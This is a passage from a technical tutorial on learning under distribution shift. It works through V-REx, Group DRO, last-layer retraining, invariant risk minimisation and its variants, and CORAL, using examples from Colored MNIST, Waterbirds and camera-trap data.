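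$$8 \times 0.8 - 7 \times 0.9 = 0.1$$

which is the rate in the test environment. The test risk of any predictor is therefore $8R_B - 7R_A$. This comes to 0.9 for the colour rule and 0.25 for the shape rule, so the training environments do contain enough information to reject colour, provided we assume that the change between them could continue much further in the same direction.

The simpler version of their method, V-REx, penalises the variance of the risks across the $m$ training environments:

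$$\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\big)$$

For losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.1, the variance is $(0.16 + 0.01 + 0.25)/3 = 0.14$. Differentiating the objective shows how the penalty acts, since the gradient from environment $e$ gets the weight

$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\big(R_e - \bar R\big)$$

where $\bar R$ is the mean risk. With $\beta = 10$, the three weights are about −1.67, 0.33 and 4.33. The negative weight means that training deliberately raises the loss in environment 1. Group DRO never does this.

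If we use error rates as the risks on Colored MNIST, the colour rule has a total risk of 0.30 and a variance of 0.0025, while the shape rule has a total risk of 0.50 and no variance. The shape rule therefore has the lower V-REx objective once $\beta$ exceeds 80. In experiments with cross-entropy loss, Krueger and colleagues found that V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

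That result depended on settings tuned on the test environment. When Krueger and colleagues chose settings using only the training environments, V-REx scored 52.1% and pooled training scored 52.0% on the version of Colored MNIST in the DomainBed benchmark suite. On three collections of ordinary images in the same suite, V-REx scored 0.5 and 0.1 points higher than pooled training on two and 0.8 points lower on the third. V-REx can therefore find the invariant feature, but there is little evidence that a practitioner would find the settings it needs without using the test environment.

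### When one environment is simply noisier

Equal risk is a poor target if some environments are harder for every possible model. Suppose fog on one camera hides so much that even the best model has an error of 25% there, compared with 5% at a clear site. The only way to equalise the errors is to make the model worse at the clear site. Group DRO has a milder version of this problem, because it keeps putting weight on the foggy site even when the model can't improve any further there.

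Noise can even make V-REx choose the spurious feature. Take a simplified version of an example by Krueger and colleagues, where an input $x_1$ causes $y$, and $y$ in turn causes another input $x_2$:

$$y = x_1 + n_y \qquad\qquad x_2 = y + n_2$$

The noise terms $n_y$ and $n_2$ are independent of $x_1$ and of each other, and all the variables have mean zero. For a linear prediction $a x_1 + b x_2$, the expected squared error is

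$$(a+b-1)^2\sigma_1^2 + (b-1)^2\sigma_y^2 + b^2\sigma_2^2$$

where $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of $x_1$, $n_y$ and $n_2$. If only $\sigma_2^2$ changes between environments, the risks are equal only when $b = 0$. The best remaining choice is $a = 1$, which predicts $y$ from its cause alone. But if only $\sigma_y^2$ changes, equal risks require $b = 1$, and the best choice is then $a = 0$. The model now relies entirely on $x_2$ and ignores the cause.

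Experiments with larger versions of this example gave similar results. When the noise in the labels varied, the squared error of V-REx's estimated weights on the spurious inputs reached 19.2 in one version, compared with 0.10 for the invariance penalty of Arjovsky and colleagues. Krueger and colleagues tried subtracting the variance of $y$ in each environment from that environment's risk, but this did not help and ruined results on tasks where V-REx had worked.

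Noisy labels and blurred photos are common in camera-trap data, so it makes sense to check why a site's loss is high before using either method. If extra training on a site's own photos hardly improves accuracy on new photos from that site, the site may be noisy, and giving it more weight is unlikely to help.

### Why weights stop mattering when a network fits everything

A large network can often classify every training example correctly with a loss near zero. The average loss and the worst environment's loss are then also near zero, so the model is close to optimal for both pooled training and Group DRO. The gradients are near zero as well, so they stay small even if an environment's weight is multiplied by 60.

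In the linear ocelot and fox example, weighting the majority and minority equally keeps the background weight at zero throughout training when all shape scores are $+1$ or $-1$. But when the majority includes a half-hidden animal, the max-margin classifier uses the background, and no choice of positive loss weights can change that classifier. Balancing changes the path of training, but if training goes on long enough, it still approaches the same classifier.

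Sagawa and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2019 on three tasks, using standard networks of the time. One was Waterbirds. In another, CelebA, a model decides whether a celebrity is blond, and blond men are rare in the data. In the third, MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words like "never" are correlated with contradiction. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

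| Training | Waterbirds, pooled | Waterbirds, Group DRO | CelebA, pooled | CelebA, Group DRO | MultiNLI, pooled | MultiNLI, Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, to convergence | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on weight size | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, every model got at least 99% of the training examples right even in its worst group, and Group DRO gained almost nothing on CelebA and MultiNLI. But it gained 17 points on Waterbirds, so the group weights can still have some influence in a network that fits all its training examples. The strong penalty multiplied the usual coefficient on squared network weights by 1,000 for CelebA and 10,000 for Waterbirds. Early stopping cut training from 50 or 300 passes through the images to one. On MultiNLI,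 it cut training from 20 passes to 3, and stronger penalties did not help.

Regularisation works because it prevents the network from fitting all the training data, so the training method determines which groups the errors fall in. Under the strong penalty, the pooled Waterbirds model classified only 35.7% of the training images in its worst group correctly, whereas Group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. This is also why regularisation alone made pooled training worse. With early stopping, Group DRO's average accuracy was one to three points lower than that of pooled training under the same conditions.

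Small groups still overfit more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before choosing the worst group, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant to tune. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

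Sampling the groups equally gives much of the gain of Group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA. After a wider search over settings, equal sampling reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 63.7% and 47.8% for pooled training and 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO. The adaptive weighting was clearly necessary only on MultiNLI, where Group DRO reached 77.7%, equal sampling 64.8% and pooled training 66.4%. For all three methods, Sagawa and colleagues used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

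V-REx also loses its effect once a network memorises the training data, because risks that are all near zero have almost no variance. On Colored MNIST, Krueger and colleagues found that long pooled training drove their penalty down even though the loss did not include it. Weighting the penalty heavily from the start does not help either, because it pushes the network towards giving the same prediction for every image. They suggest raising the weight when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to grow, but they derived this rule from the Colored MNIST runs and did not test it on another task.

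### Retraining only the last layer

Weighting the whole training run may be unnecessary if pooled training already learns the right features but combines them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by training networks on Waterbirds and then replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. When every bird in the training set stood on its usual background, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94.0%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. The networks had learned to recognise the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

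Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), first trains a network on all the data by ordinary pooling. It then freezes every layer but the last, and replaces the last with a new linear classifier fitted to the network's representations of a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Kirichenko and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty that lets the classifier drop unhelpful features, and averaged the weights over ten random balanced subsets. The table gives worst-group accuracy, including on the toxic-comment dataset from *WILDS*.

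| | Pooled training | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% |

DFR roughly matches Group DRO and needs group labels only for the held-out data. It has an advantage, though, because it trains on validation data that Group DRO uses only for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group labels for validation data should use them to fit the model. DFR's gain also comes with a drop in average accuracy, from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 92.1% to 87.2% on the comments.

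These results suggest that, on such tasks, pooled training goes wrong mainly in the last layer. The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. But Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in networks without this pretraining. They stacked a simple digit above a harder picture and made the digit agree with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. At 95% and 99%, a linear classifier could recover the harder feature from the representation almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone. At 100%, it still did well when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a photo of a car or truck.

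A new last layer cannot use information that earlier layers have discarded. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) reports that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers, and that fitting the classifier to features from all layers improves worst-group accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that retraining the last layer made an ImageNet network only somewhat less reliant on texture. When shape and texture conflicted, the original network followed shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on them gave 81.4%.

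Hill and colleagues investigated why retraining the last layer had seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. They found that the benefit depended on the balance of groups in the held-out set, and that retraining gave no improvement over pooling when this balance was the same as in the training set. Earlier methods had improved the balance without using group labels, for example by balancing the classes or by giving more weight to examples that the first model got wrong. Hill and colleagues had first suspected that the benefit came from how networks compress the training examples of each class towards a single point, but their measurements did not support this.

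The held-out set need not be exactly balanced. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) replaced the usual held-out set in DFR and three related methods with an unbalanced one of the same size that needed fewer rare examples. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA stayed the same or improved. This helps when rare examples are hard to collect, as examples of foxes in deep forest might be.

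*Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026) compares these methods by training small classifiers on the same frozen image features, using Waterbirds, CelebA and two other datasets, one of which tests on new environments. With correct environment labels, DFR had the highest worst-group accuracy of the five label-based methods tested, averaging 62.5% across the datasets, compared with 47.8% for ordinary training with balanced classes. The paper's own method, which uses no environment labels, reached 65.3%. It uses a vision-language model to identify which parts of each image matter for the task, then swaps the other parts between training images. Adding Group DRO raised its accuracy to 68.0% and adding DFR raised it to 69.6%, so weighting by group still helped when the backgrounds had been swapped.

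## Requiring one classifier to be optimal in every environment

Group DRO and last-layer retraining work best when someone has already identified the spurious feature and labelled it for each example. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to find such features from environment labels alone. It uses the fact that the best weight for a spurious feature differs between environments. On Colored MNIST, for example, colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in environment A and 80% in environment B, so the best classifier for A relies on colour more. IRM looks for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment.

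### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from research on finding causes in data. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) starts from the fact that a rule that predicts a quantity from all its direct causes stays correct when other parts of the system change, provided that nothing interferes with the quantity itself. A rule that relies on the quantity's effects may fail when those parts change.

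Their method, invariant causal prediction, uses this property in reverse. It fits a regression for every subset of the inputs and accepts a subset if the same coefficients and error distribution fit every environment. It then reports only the inputs that appear in every accepted subset.

In the earlier example, $x_1$ causes $y$ and $y$ causes $x_2$. Suppose both noise terms have variance 1 and two environments differ only in the variance of $x_1$, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second.

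| Inputs used | First environment | Second environment | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | error variance 2 | error variance 5 | no |
| $x_1$ | coefficient 1 | coefficient 1 | yes |
| $x_2$ | coefficient 0.67 | coefficient 0.83 | no |
| Both | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | yes |

Both accepted subsets contain $x_1$, so the method correctly reports $x_1$ as a cause. The pair passes only because the noise in $x_2$ happens to be the same in both environments, and a third environment with more of this noise would rule it out. Reporting only the inputs that all accepted subsets share helps prevent such coincidences from producing false causes. With real samples, the method uses statistical tests, and the probability of reporting a false cause stays below a level that the user chooses. However, the method can miss real causes. If the environments are identical, even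 the empty subset passes, so the method reports nothing.

Invariant causal prediction is hard to apply to photos. The number of input subsets to test doubles with each input, so 20 inputs give over a million. A single pixel also has no stable relation to the species, since useful quantities, such as an animal's shape, depend on many pixels. Finally, the method requires errors to have the same distribution in every environment. This is too strict when one camera's photos are foggier than another's, because the errors differ even if the same rule is best for both.

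### The IRM objective

Arjovsky and colleagues learn the inputs instead of selecting them. Let $\Phi$ be a representation and $w$ a classifier that turns it into a prediction. IRM solves

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

This is a two-level problem. The inner level is a separate minimisation for each environment, which ensures that no other classifier on the same representation would do better there. The outer level minimises total risk over the representations and classifiers that satisfy this constraint. With squared error or cross-entropy, satisfying it means that examples with the same representation have the same average label in every environment where they occur. The spread of the labels may differ, so a foggy camera need not violate the constraint.

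We can work out what meets this requirement on Colored MNIST. We code shape as $+1$ if it suggests label 1 and $-1$ if it suggests label 0, and code colour the same way. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of label 1, which is the logarithm of the ratio of label 1's probability to label 0's. If a feature is right with probability $p$, its best weight is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Errors in shape and colour are independent here, so each feature has the same best weight whether the classifier uses one or both.

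| Representation | Best weights in A | Best weights in B | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.10 | 1.10 | yes |
| Colour | 2.20 | 1.39 | no |
| Shape and colour | 1.10 and 2.20 | 1.10 and 1.39 | no |
| Neither | – | – | yes |

A representation that ignores the image also meets the requirement, because predicting 50% is then optimal in both environments. But it has a higher risk than one that uses shape, so IRM selects shape.

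IRM and invariant causal prediction choose differently among the candidates that pass. In the regression example, both $x_1$ alone and the pair pass, and IRM selects the pair because its squared error is 0.5 instead of 1. IRM therefore depends more than invariant causal prediction on training environments that expose every spurious feature.

### The practical version, IRMv1

Nobody can solve the two-level problem exactly for a large network, so Arjovsky and colleagues turned the constraint into a penalty. The distance between $w$ and the best classifier in each environment works poorly as a penalty. If the representation shrinks a spurious input almost to zero, the best classifier compensates with a huge weight, so the distance is very large even though the representation is close to the correct one, which removes the input completely.

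They instead fix the classifier and measure the slope of the risk. Any rescaling of the classifier can be undone by the representation, so they let $\Phi$ produce the prediction itself and multiply it by a dummy classifier $w$, a single number set to 1. If changing $w$ slightly would reduce the risk in some environment, the prediction is not optimal there. The resulting method, IRMv1, minimises

$$\sum_e \Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,D_e^2\Big], \qquad D_e = \frac{d}{dw}R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}$$

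where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. For a network that puts weight $b$ on colour and ignores shape, the cross-entropy loss gives

$$D_e = b\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-b}} - p_e\right)$$

where $p_e$ is the probability that colour is right. Pooled over both environments, colour is right 85% of the time and its best weight is 1.73. The slope is then $-0.087$ in A, where a larger weight would be better, and $+0.087$ in B, where a smaller one would. With a weight of 1.10 on shape, both slopes are zero. The colour rule has a total risk of 0.85 and a total penalty of 0.015, while the shape rule has a risk of 1.12 and no penalty. Between these two rules, IRMv1 prefers shape once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

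In the original experiment, the IRMv1 penalty raised test accuracy on Colored MNIST from 17.1% to 66.9%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points over ten runs. Accuracy in the training environments averaged 70.8%. Arjovsky and colleagues also compared how often images with the same network output had label 1 in each environment. These frequencies were much closer across environments for the IRMv1 network than for the pooled one. They still differed at extreme outputs, which the researchers attribute to the small number of images there.

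They also tested regressions with ten inputs that cause $y$ and ten that $y$ causes. Across eight versions of this task, IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately, often with errors orders of magnitude below those of pooled training. Invariant causal prediction usually gave little weight to the inputs that $y$ causes, but it also left out many true causes.

These results support IRM only if the training environments reveal which features are spurious, a predictor that is invariant across those environments stays invariant in new ones, and the scalar penalty detects violations of invariance. Later work found problems with all three assumptions.

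### Too few environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked how many environments IRM needs to eliminate every spurious feature. In their model, the label is $+1$ or $-1$, and each feature is normally distributed around a mean that changes sign with the label. The means of the invariant features are the same everywhere, while those of the $d_s$ spurious features vary by environment. The input is a linear mixture of all the features, and the predictor is linear. With more than $d_s$ environments, every predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint uses only invariant features, apart from degenerate cases. With $d_s$ or fewer environments whose spurious means are linearly independent, some predictor that satisfies the constraint uses spurious features and has lower risk than the best invariant one. IRM therefore selects a predictor that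 can fail in a new environment.

A spurious combination of cues can meet this requirement even when no single cue does. Suppose there are two background cues, vegetation and light, each with variance 1. For ocelots ($y = +1$), their means are 2 and 1 in environment A, and 1 and 2 in environment B. For foxes, the signs are reversed. The best weight on each cue differs between the environments, but the sum of the cues has a mean of 3 for ocelots and a variance of 2 in both. The best weight on the sum is therefore $2\times 3/2 = 3$ in both environments, so a classifier that uses only the sum meets the requirement.

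If a shape score with mean 1 and variance 1 is the only invariant feature, using it alone gives 84% accuracy, while using only the sum of the background cues gives 98%. IRM would use shape and the sum together, which gives 99%. At a site where the two cues have means of $-2$ and $-1$, that predictor is right only 7% of the time. Adding a training environment where both means are 1 would solve the problem, because no useful combination of the cues would then have the same mean in all three environments.

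Arjovsky and colleagues' own condition for linear models is more demanding. It requires more than $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently varied environments, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the rank of the representation (the number of independent combinations of inputs it keeps). For their experiments with 20 inputs, 10 of them invariant, that means more than 12 environments, but they got good results with three.

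This is probably because a single number controlled the noise in each environment, so the ten spurious inputs became more or less reliable together. The same happens in the example above if the cues' means are 2 and 1 in A but 4 and 2 in B. The only combinations of cues with the same mean in both environments have a mean of zero, so they don't help identify the species. Two environments are therefore enough, however many cues change together in this way.

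The number of environments needed depends on how many ways the spurious features vary independently. A few hundred camera sites might cover the main ones, but three hospitals probably do not. Nobody knows how many there are for real photos, so Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition is more useful as a warning about having few environments than as a test practitioners can apply.

### New data far from the training data

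For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a different problem, which adding environments won't necessarily fix. They construct a predictor that uses only invariant features when an image's spurious features lie close to those of some training environment, and otherwise uses all features, as pooled training does. Its IRM penalty is tiny because it departs from the ideal predictor on almost no training images.

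The bounds become extreme when there are many spurious features. With 100 of them, each with noise of variance 1, one version of the predictor differs from the ideal on at most about 4 in a million training images. Suppose there are ten training environments, and the spurious means in a new environment differ from those in every training environment by 4.4 standard deviations per feature. The predictor then gives the same label as the pooled predictor on more than 99.9% of the new images. If the spurious features also point towards the wrong label strongly enough, the predictor mislabels nearly all of the new images.

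Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM offers no fundamental improvement over pooled training in this setting. They expect pooling to work just as well if new environments resemble the old ones. If the new environments differ a lot, IRM has no guarantee. They extend both results to similar penalties, including V-REx's variance penalty.

The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. The constructed predictor switches its behaviour only on unfamiliar inputs, but pooled training can fail even on familiar ones, as it does in the test environment of Colored MNIST. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the predictor relies on environments that barely overlap, which let the representation memorise where each one lies.

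The theorem also proves only that a bad predictor with a low objective exists, and gradient descent may not find it. The concern is still real for camera traps, because a new site can look unlike any in training, and good behaviour at the old sites is then weak evidence of how the network will behave there.

### Where the scalar penalty misses a violation

Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1 can fail even with unlimited data and, in some cases, infinitely many training environments. IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the loss. A model whose outputs are too large on some images and too small on others can pass this check, because the errors cancel.

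Their example reduces Colored MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour, with labels of $+1$ and $-1$ and half the squared error as the loss. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and 10% at test. The table compares pooled training with the full IRM objective and with IRMv1 when its constraint is satisfied exactly. The outputs are for images whose shape suggests $+1$.

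| | Pooled training | Full IRM | IRMv1 constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output if colour agrees with shape | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Output if colour disagrees with shape | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in the training environments | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Loss at test | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The full objective forces the output not to depend on colour, but IRMv1's constraint allows a predictor that depends on colour even more than the pooled one does. When colour and shape agree, this predictor outputs 0.96, which is slightly too high because the best outputs in the two environments are 0.95 and 0.93. When they disagree, it outputs 0.29, which is too low because the best outputs are 0.38 and 0.50. Scaling all the outputs down would help the first group of images and harm the second, and the two effects balance exactly in both environments.

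All three predictors have 90% accuracy at test, because the sign of the output always follows shape. The harm is to the probabilities, which matter to an ecologist who reviews only the photos the model is unsure about. The example still shows that a zero penalty does not prove that a predictor is invariant. Kamath and colleagues also show that full IRM can choose badly between invariant predictors. The risk of an invariant predictor can differ between environments, so the one with the lowest training risk may not be the best in a new environment.

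### Which shifts favour IRM

The sample-complexity analysis by Ahuja and colleagues shows where IRM can be worth these risks. Under covariate shift, IRM and pooled training approach the same predictor as the data grow, and need similar amounts of data to get close to it. Ahuja and colleagues find neither method clearly better, in theory or on their covariate-shift version of Colored MNIST.

IRM has an advantage over pooled training when the spurious feature is an effect of the label, as colour is in the original Colored MNIST, or when a hidden factor influences both. The season, for example, could affect both which animals pass a camera and how green the background is. In these cases, a model trained on pooled data keeps using the spurious feature however much data it has. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for linear and polynomial models, IRM comes close to the ideal predictor with a finite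 amount of data. IRM also did much better than pooling on three versions of Colored MNIST, in which colour was an effect of the label, was linked to it by a hidden factor, or both.

The guarantee requires many examples and many environments. If the constraint holds to within $\epsilon$, the distance from the ideal predictor is at most proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$, while the required number of examples grows like $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the guaranteed distance therefore takes 16 times as many examples. The number of environments has to grow like $n^p$ for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $p$, so a quadratic in 100 inputs needs on the order of 10,000 environments. The analysis counters the claim that IRM never improves on pooling, but many environments are still needed. It covers some non-linear models, but only by assuming a polynomial form, which limits how strangely a predictor can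 behave far from the training data.

IRM has no clear theoretical advantage when people label photos by looking at them, a setting that is often close to covariate shift. The case for using IRM is stronger when the label comes from outside the input, as in the earlier biopsy example.

### Fixing the average output for each label

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, trace the failure in Kamath and colleagues' example to the form of IRMv1's constraint. For an output $o$ and squared error, it requires

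$$\mathbb{E}_e[o\,y] = \mathbb{E}_e[o^2]$$

in each environment. The right-hand side can itself change between environments, so the constraint does not force anything to stay the same across them. Huh and Baidya's alternative, MRI, swaps the roles of output and label. It requires the average output for each label to be the same in every environment. The practical version, MRI-v1, checks only that

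$$\mathbb{E}_{e_1}[o\,y] = \mathbb{E}_{e_2}[o\,y]$$

for every pair of training environments.

This solves the two-input example. Let $u$ be the output when shape and colour both suggest $+1$, and $v$ the output when only shape does. The constraint becomes

$$0.70u + 0.10v = 0.65u + 0.15v$$

so $u = v$ and the predictor must ignore colour. Unlike IRMv1's constraint, this one is linear in the outputs. Huh and Baidya also analyse a regression with one invariant feature, one spurious feature and two environments. Four predictors satisfy IRMv1's constraint exactly, and one that uses the spurious feature has lower training loss than the invariant one. MRI-v1 has a single optimum, the invariant predictor. They also report that MRI-v1 strongly outperformed IRMv1 on image tasks and came close to the best possible result.

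Huh and Baidya's guarantee for MRI-v1 with linear models requires more training environments than spurious dimensions, so the method does not resolve the objection about the number of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same condition for IRM, although Huh and Baidya's guarantee allows more general distributions.

It also assumes that each label has the same frequency in every environment, which is clearly false for camera traps. Suppose a good model's average output is 0.9 for ocelots and $-0.5$ for foxes at every site. Then $\mathbb{E}[o\,y]$ is 0.70 where the two species are equally common but 0.86 where 90% of the animals are ocelots. MRI-v1 would penalise the model even though its average output for each species is the same at both sites.

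Checking each label separately, as full MRI does, avoids this problem but not all similar ones. If the ocelots at one site are usually half hidden, a good model's average output for ocelots should be lower there. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a related result for methods that match the whole distribution of the representation within each label. In a simple task where only the frequencies of the inputs change, these methods almost always reject every useful representation, even though pooled training would work. MRI has the weaker requirement of matching only averages, but changes in how visible the animals are would still cause trouble.

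### Learning the penalty weight

Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, keep the slope of the risk but change how the penalty uses it. They build on an interpretation of IRM's penalty as a total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its range. They replace the squares of the slopes with the square of their average absolute size, and the fixed $\lambda$ with a small neural network that takes the main model's parameters as input. Training alternates between updating the main model to lower the whole objective and updating the small network to increase the penalty.

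The table compares ordinary IRM with this method on four tasks where both had environment labels. It gives the average accuracy over the test environments and the accuracy in the worst one.

| Task | IRM, average | Learned weight, average | IRM, worst | Learned weight, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data | 86.7% | 89.4% | 85.6% | 88.8% |
| Smiling faces (CelebA) | 76.3% | 79.5% | 74.1% | 75.6% |
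| Land cover | 64.7% | 66.7% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
| Income | 82.6% | 84.4% | 80.5% | 82.0% |

Most of the gain comes from learning the weight, since the absolute-size penalty with a fixed weight changed average accuracy by between $-0.5$ and $+1.2$ points. The gains are consistent but modest compared with the standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.9 points over ten runs. The comparison does not include pooled training, so it does not show whether either version was worth using on these tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of Colored MNIST, but their results are not comparable with the original ones because their version has ten digit classes and three background colours, and they trained without environment labels.

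Learning the weight helps with the practical difficulty of choosing $\lambda$, but not with the main objections. In Kamath and colleagues' example, the slope is exactly zero in every environment, so the penalty is zero whatever its weight. The spurious sum of background cues also has zero slope, so the penalty does not rule it out. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training environments may be too similar for such methods to work, and name greater diversity as a direction for future research.

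Their convergence theorem also shows only that training settles somewhere, not that it settles at a good solution. The theorem sets the length of the $k$-th update to $1/k^p$ with $p$ greater than 1, and these lengths have a finite sum, so training must settle wherever it is heading. With $p = 2$, the main model's parameters can never move more than about 1.64 from their starting point.

### Training with the penalty

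Anyone who still wants to use IRMv1 has to choose the penalty's strength, $\lambda$, and when to apply it. A small $\lambda$ leaves the pooled solution almost unchanged. A very large one can push the network towards an output of zero for every image, which also makes all the slopes zero. Useful values vary widely. In the simplified Colored MNIST calculation, shape beats colour when $\lambda$ is above about 19, while Arjovsky and colleagues' sample code for a linear regression weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the loss.

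Huh and Baidya note that enforcing the constraint exactly requires a weight that keeps growing during training, which makes training slow and unstable. They instead use an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a second term that accumulates past violations of the constraint, so a moderate weight, around 10 in their case, is enough.

A common precaution is to train the network first with little or no penalty. This warm-up gives it time to learn useful features before the penalty can push it towards a constant output. On their simulated data, Wang and colleagues began learning the penalty weight only at epoch 2,001, but that number is unlikely to suit another task. Arjovsky and colleagues show that IRMv1 is sensitive to its starting point even for linear models, because the predictors that satisfy the constraint form several disconnected groups. The length of the warm-up can therefore affect which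 solution training finds.

If the warm-up is too long, the network may fit all its training data, and then the penalty disappears. For cross-entropy, let $m$ be the network's score in favour of the correct label, negative when the prediction is wrong. Each example contributes

$$-\frac{m}{1+e^{m}}$$

to the average that makes up $D_e$. This is $-0.24$ at $m=2$, $-0.03$ at $m=5$ and $-0.0005$ at $m=10$. If the network has memorised every training label with a score of 10, the squared slope in each environment is about 0.0000002. Even with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, the loss and penalty together come to only about 0.02 per environment, compared with 0.56 for the shape rule on Colored MNIST. IRMv1 then favours the network that memorised its data, whatever features it uses on new images.

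V-REx and Group DRO have the same weakness, and early stopping or strong regularisation makes sense here too. In the original Colored MNIST experiment, IRMv1's training accuracy was 70.8%, below the 75% achievable from shape alone, so memorisation had not made the penalty ineffective. A modern image network trained on a few hundred photos per site could fit its training data much more easily.

Small environments also inflate the penalty, because a slope estimated from few examples is noisy and squaring it adds the variance of the noise. For the ideal shape rule on Colored MNIST, the true slope is zero, but squaring an estimate from 30 images gives about 0.0075 on average, which is as large as the colour rule's true penalty in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by multiplying slopes from two separate random batches from the same environment. The product is correct on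 average but still noisy, and it can't be computed for a camera site with a single photo. Kamath and colleagues describe IRM as extremely fragile to sampling, since a predictor that is invariant on the true distributions may not be invariant on the samples.

A check on held-out photos from the training environments can catch some of these failures. For each environment, the check finds the single multiplier that would most improve the network's outputs. On Colored MNIST, the best multiplier for the pooled colour rule is about 1.27 in A and 0.80 in B, while for the shape rule it is 1 in both. The photos must be held out because the difference can disappear on training photos that the network has memorised. Catching cancelling errors like those in Kamath and colleagues' example also requires grouping photos by the network's output and comparing how often each label occurs within each group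 across environments, as Arjovsky and colleagues did. Neither check can detect a spurious combination that is equally reliable in all the training environments.

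## Matching features and gradients across environments

IRM constrains the classifier on top of the representation, whereas older methods constrain the representation itself, so that photos from different sites produce vectors with similar distributions. The idea comes from domain adaptation, which matches the vectors from training photos to those from unlabelled photos of the test environment. Domain generalisation uses the same losses to match the training environments to each other, in the hope that vectors from a new site will have a similar distribution too.

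### Matching means and covariances

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares summary statistics of the representation. For environments $e$ and $e'$, let $\mu_e$ and $\mu_{e'}$ be the mean vectors of a representation with $d$ numbers, and $C_e$ and $C_{e'}$ the covariance matrices. The penalty is

$$\|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2 + \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\|C_e-C_{e'}\|_F^2$$

where the last norm adds up the squared differences between corresponding entries of the two matrices. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, used only the covariance term, and later versions often add the means. At each step, training computes these statistics from the current batch, averages the penalty over pairs of environments and adds it, times a weight $\lambda$, to the classification loss. The penalty alone would be useless, because a network can make it zero by mapping every photo to the same point. Sun and Saenko set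 $\lambda$ so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training.

In Colored MNIST, this penalty can leave a model relying on colour. With shape and colour coded as $+1$ or $-1$, each has variance 1 in both training environments, but their covariance is 0.4 in A and 0.3 in B. A representation that contains both features therefore has a penalty of $2\times 0.1^2/16 = 0.00125$. Dropping either feature reduces the penalty to zero, and the classification loss is lower if the model keeps colour. Matching more statistics would not help, because colour alone has the same distribution in both environments.

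CORAL can also treat two different distributions as equal. Suppose a feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability at one site. At another site, it is 0 on three quarters of the photos and $+2$ or $-2$ equally often on the rest. The feature has mean 0 and variance 1 at both sites. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges this limit but reports that the method works fairly well in practice.

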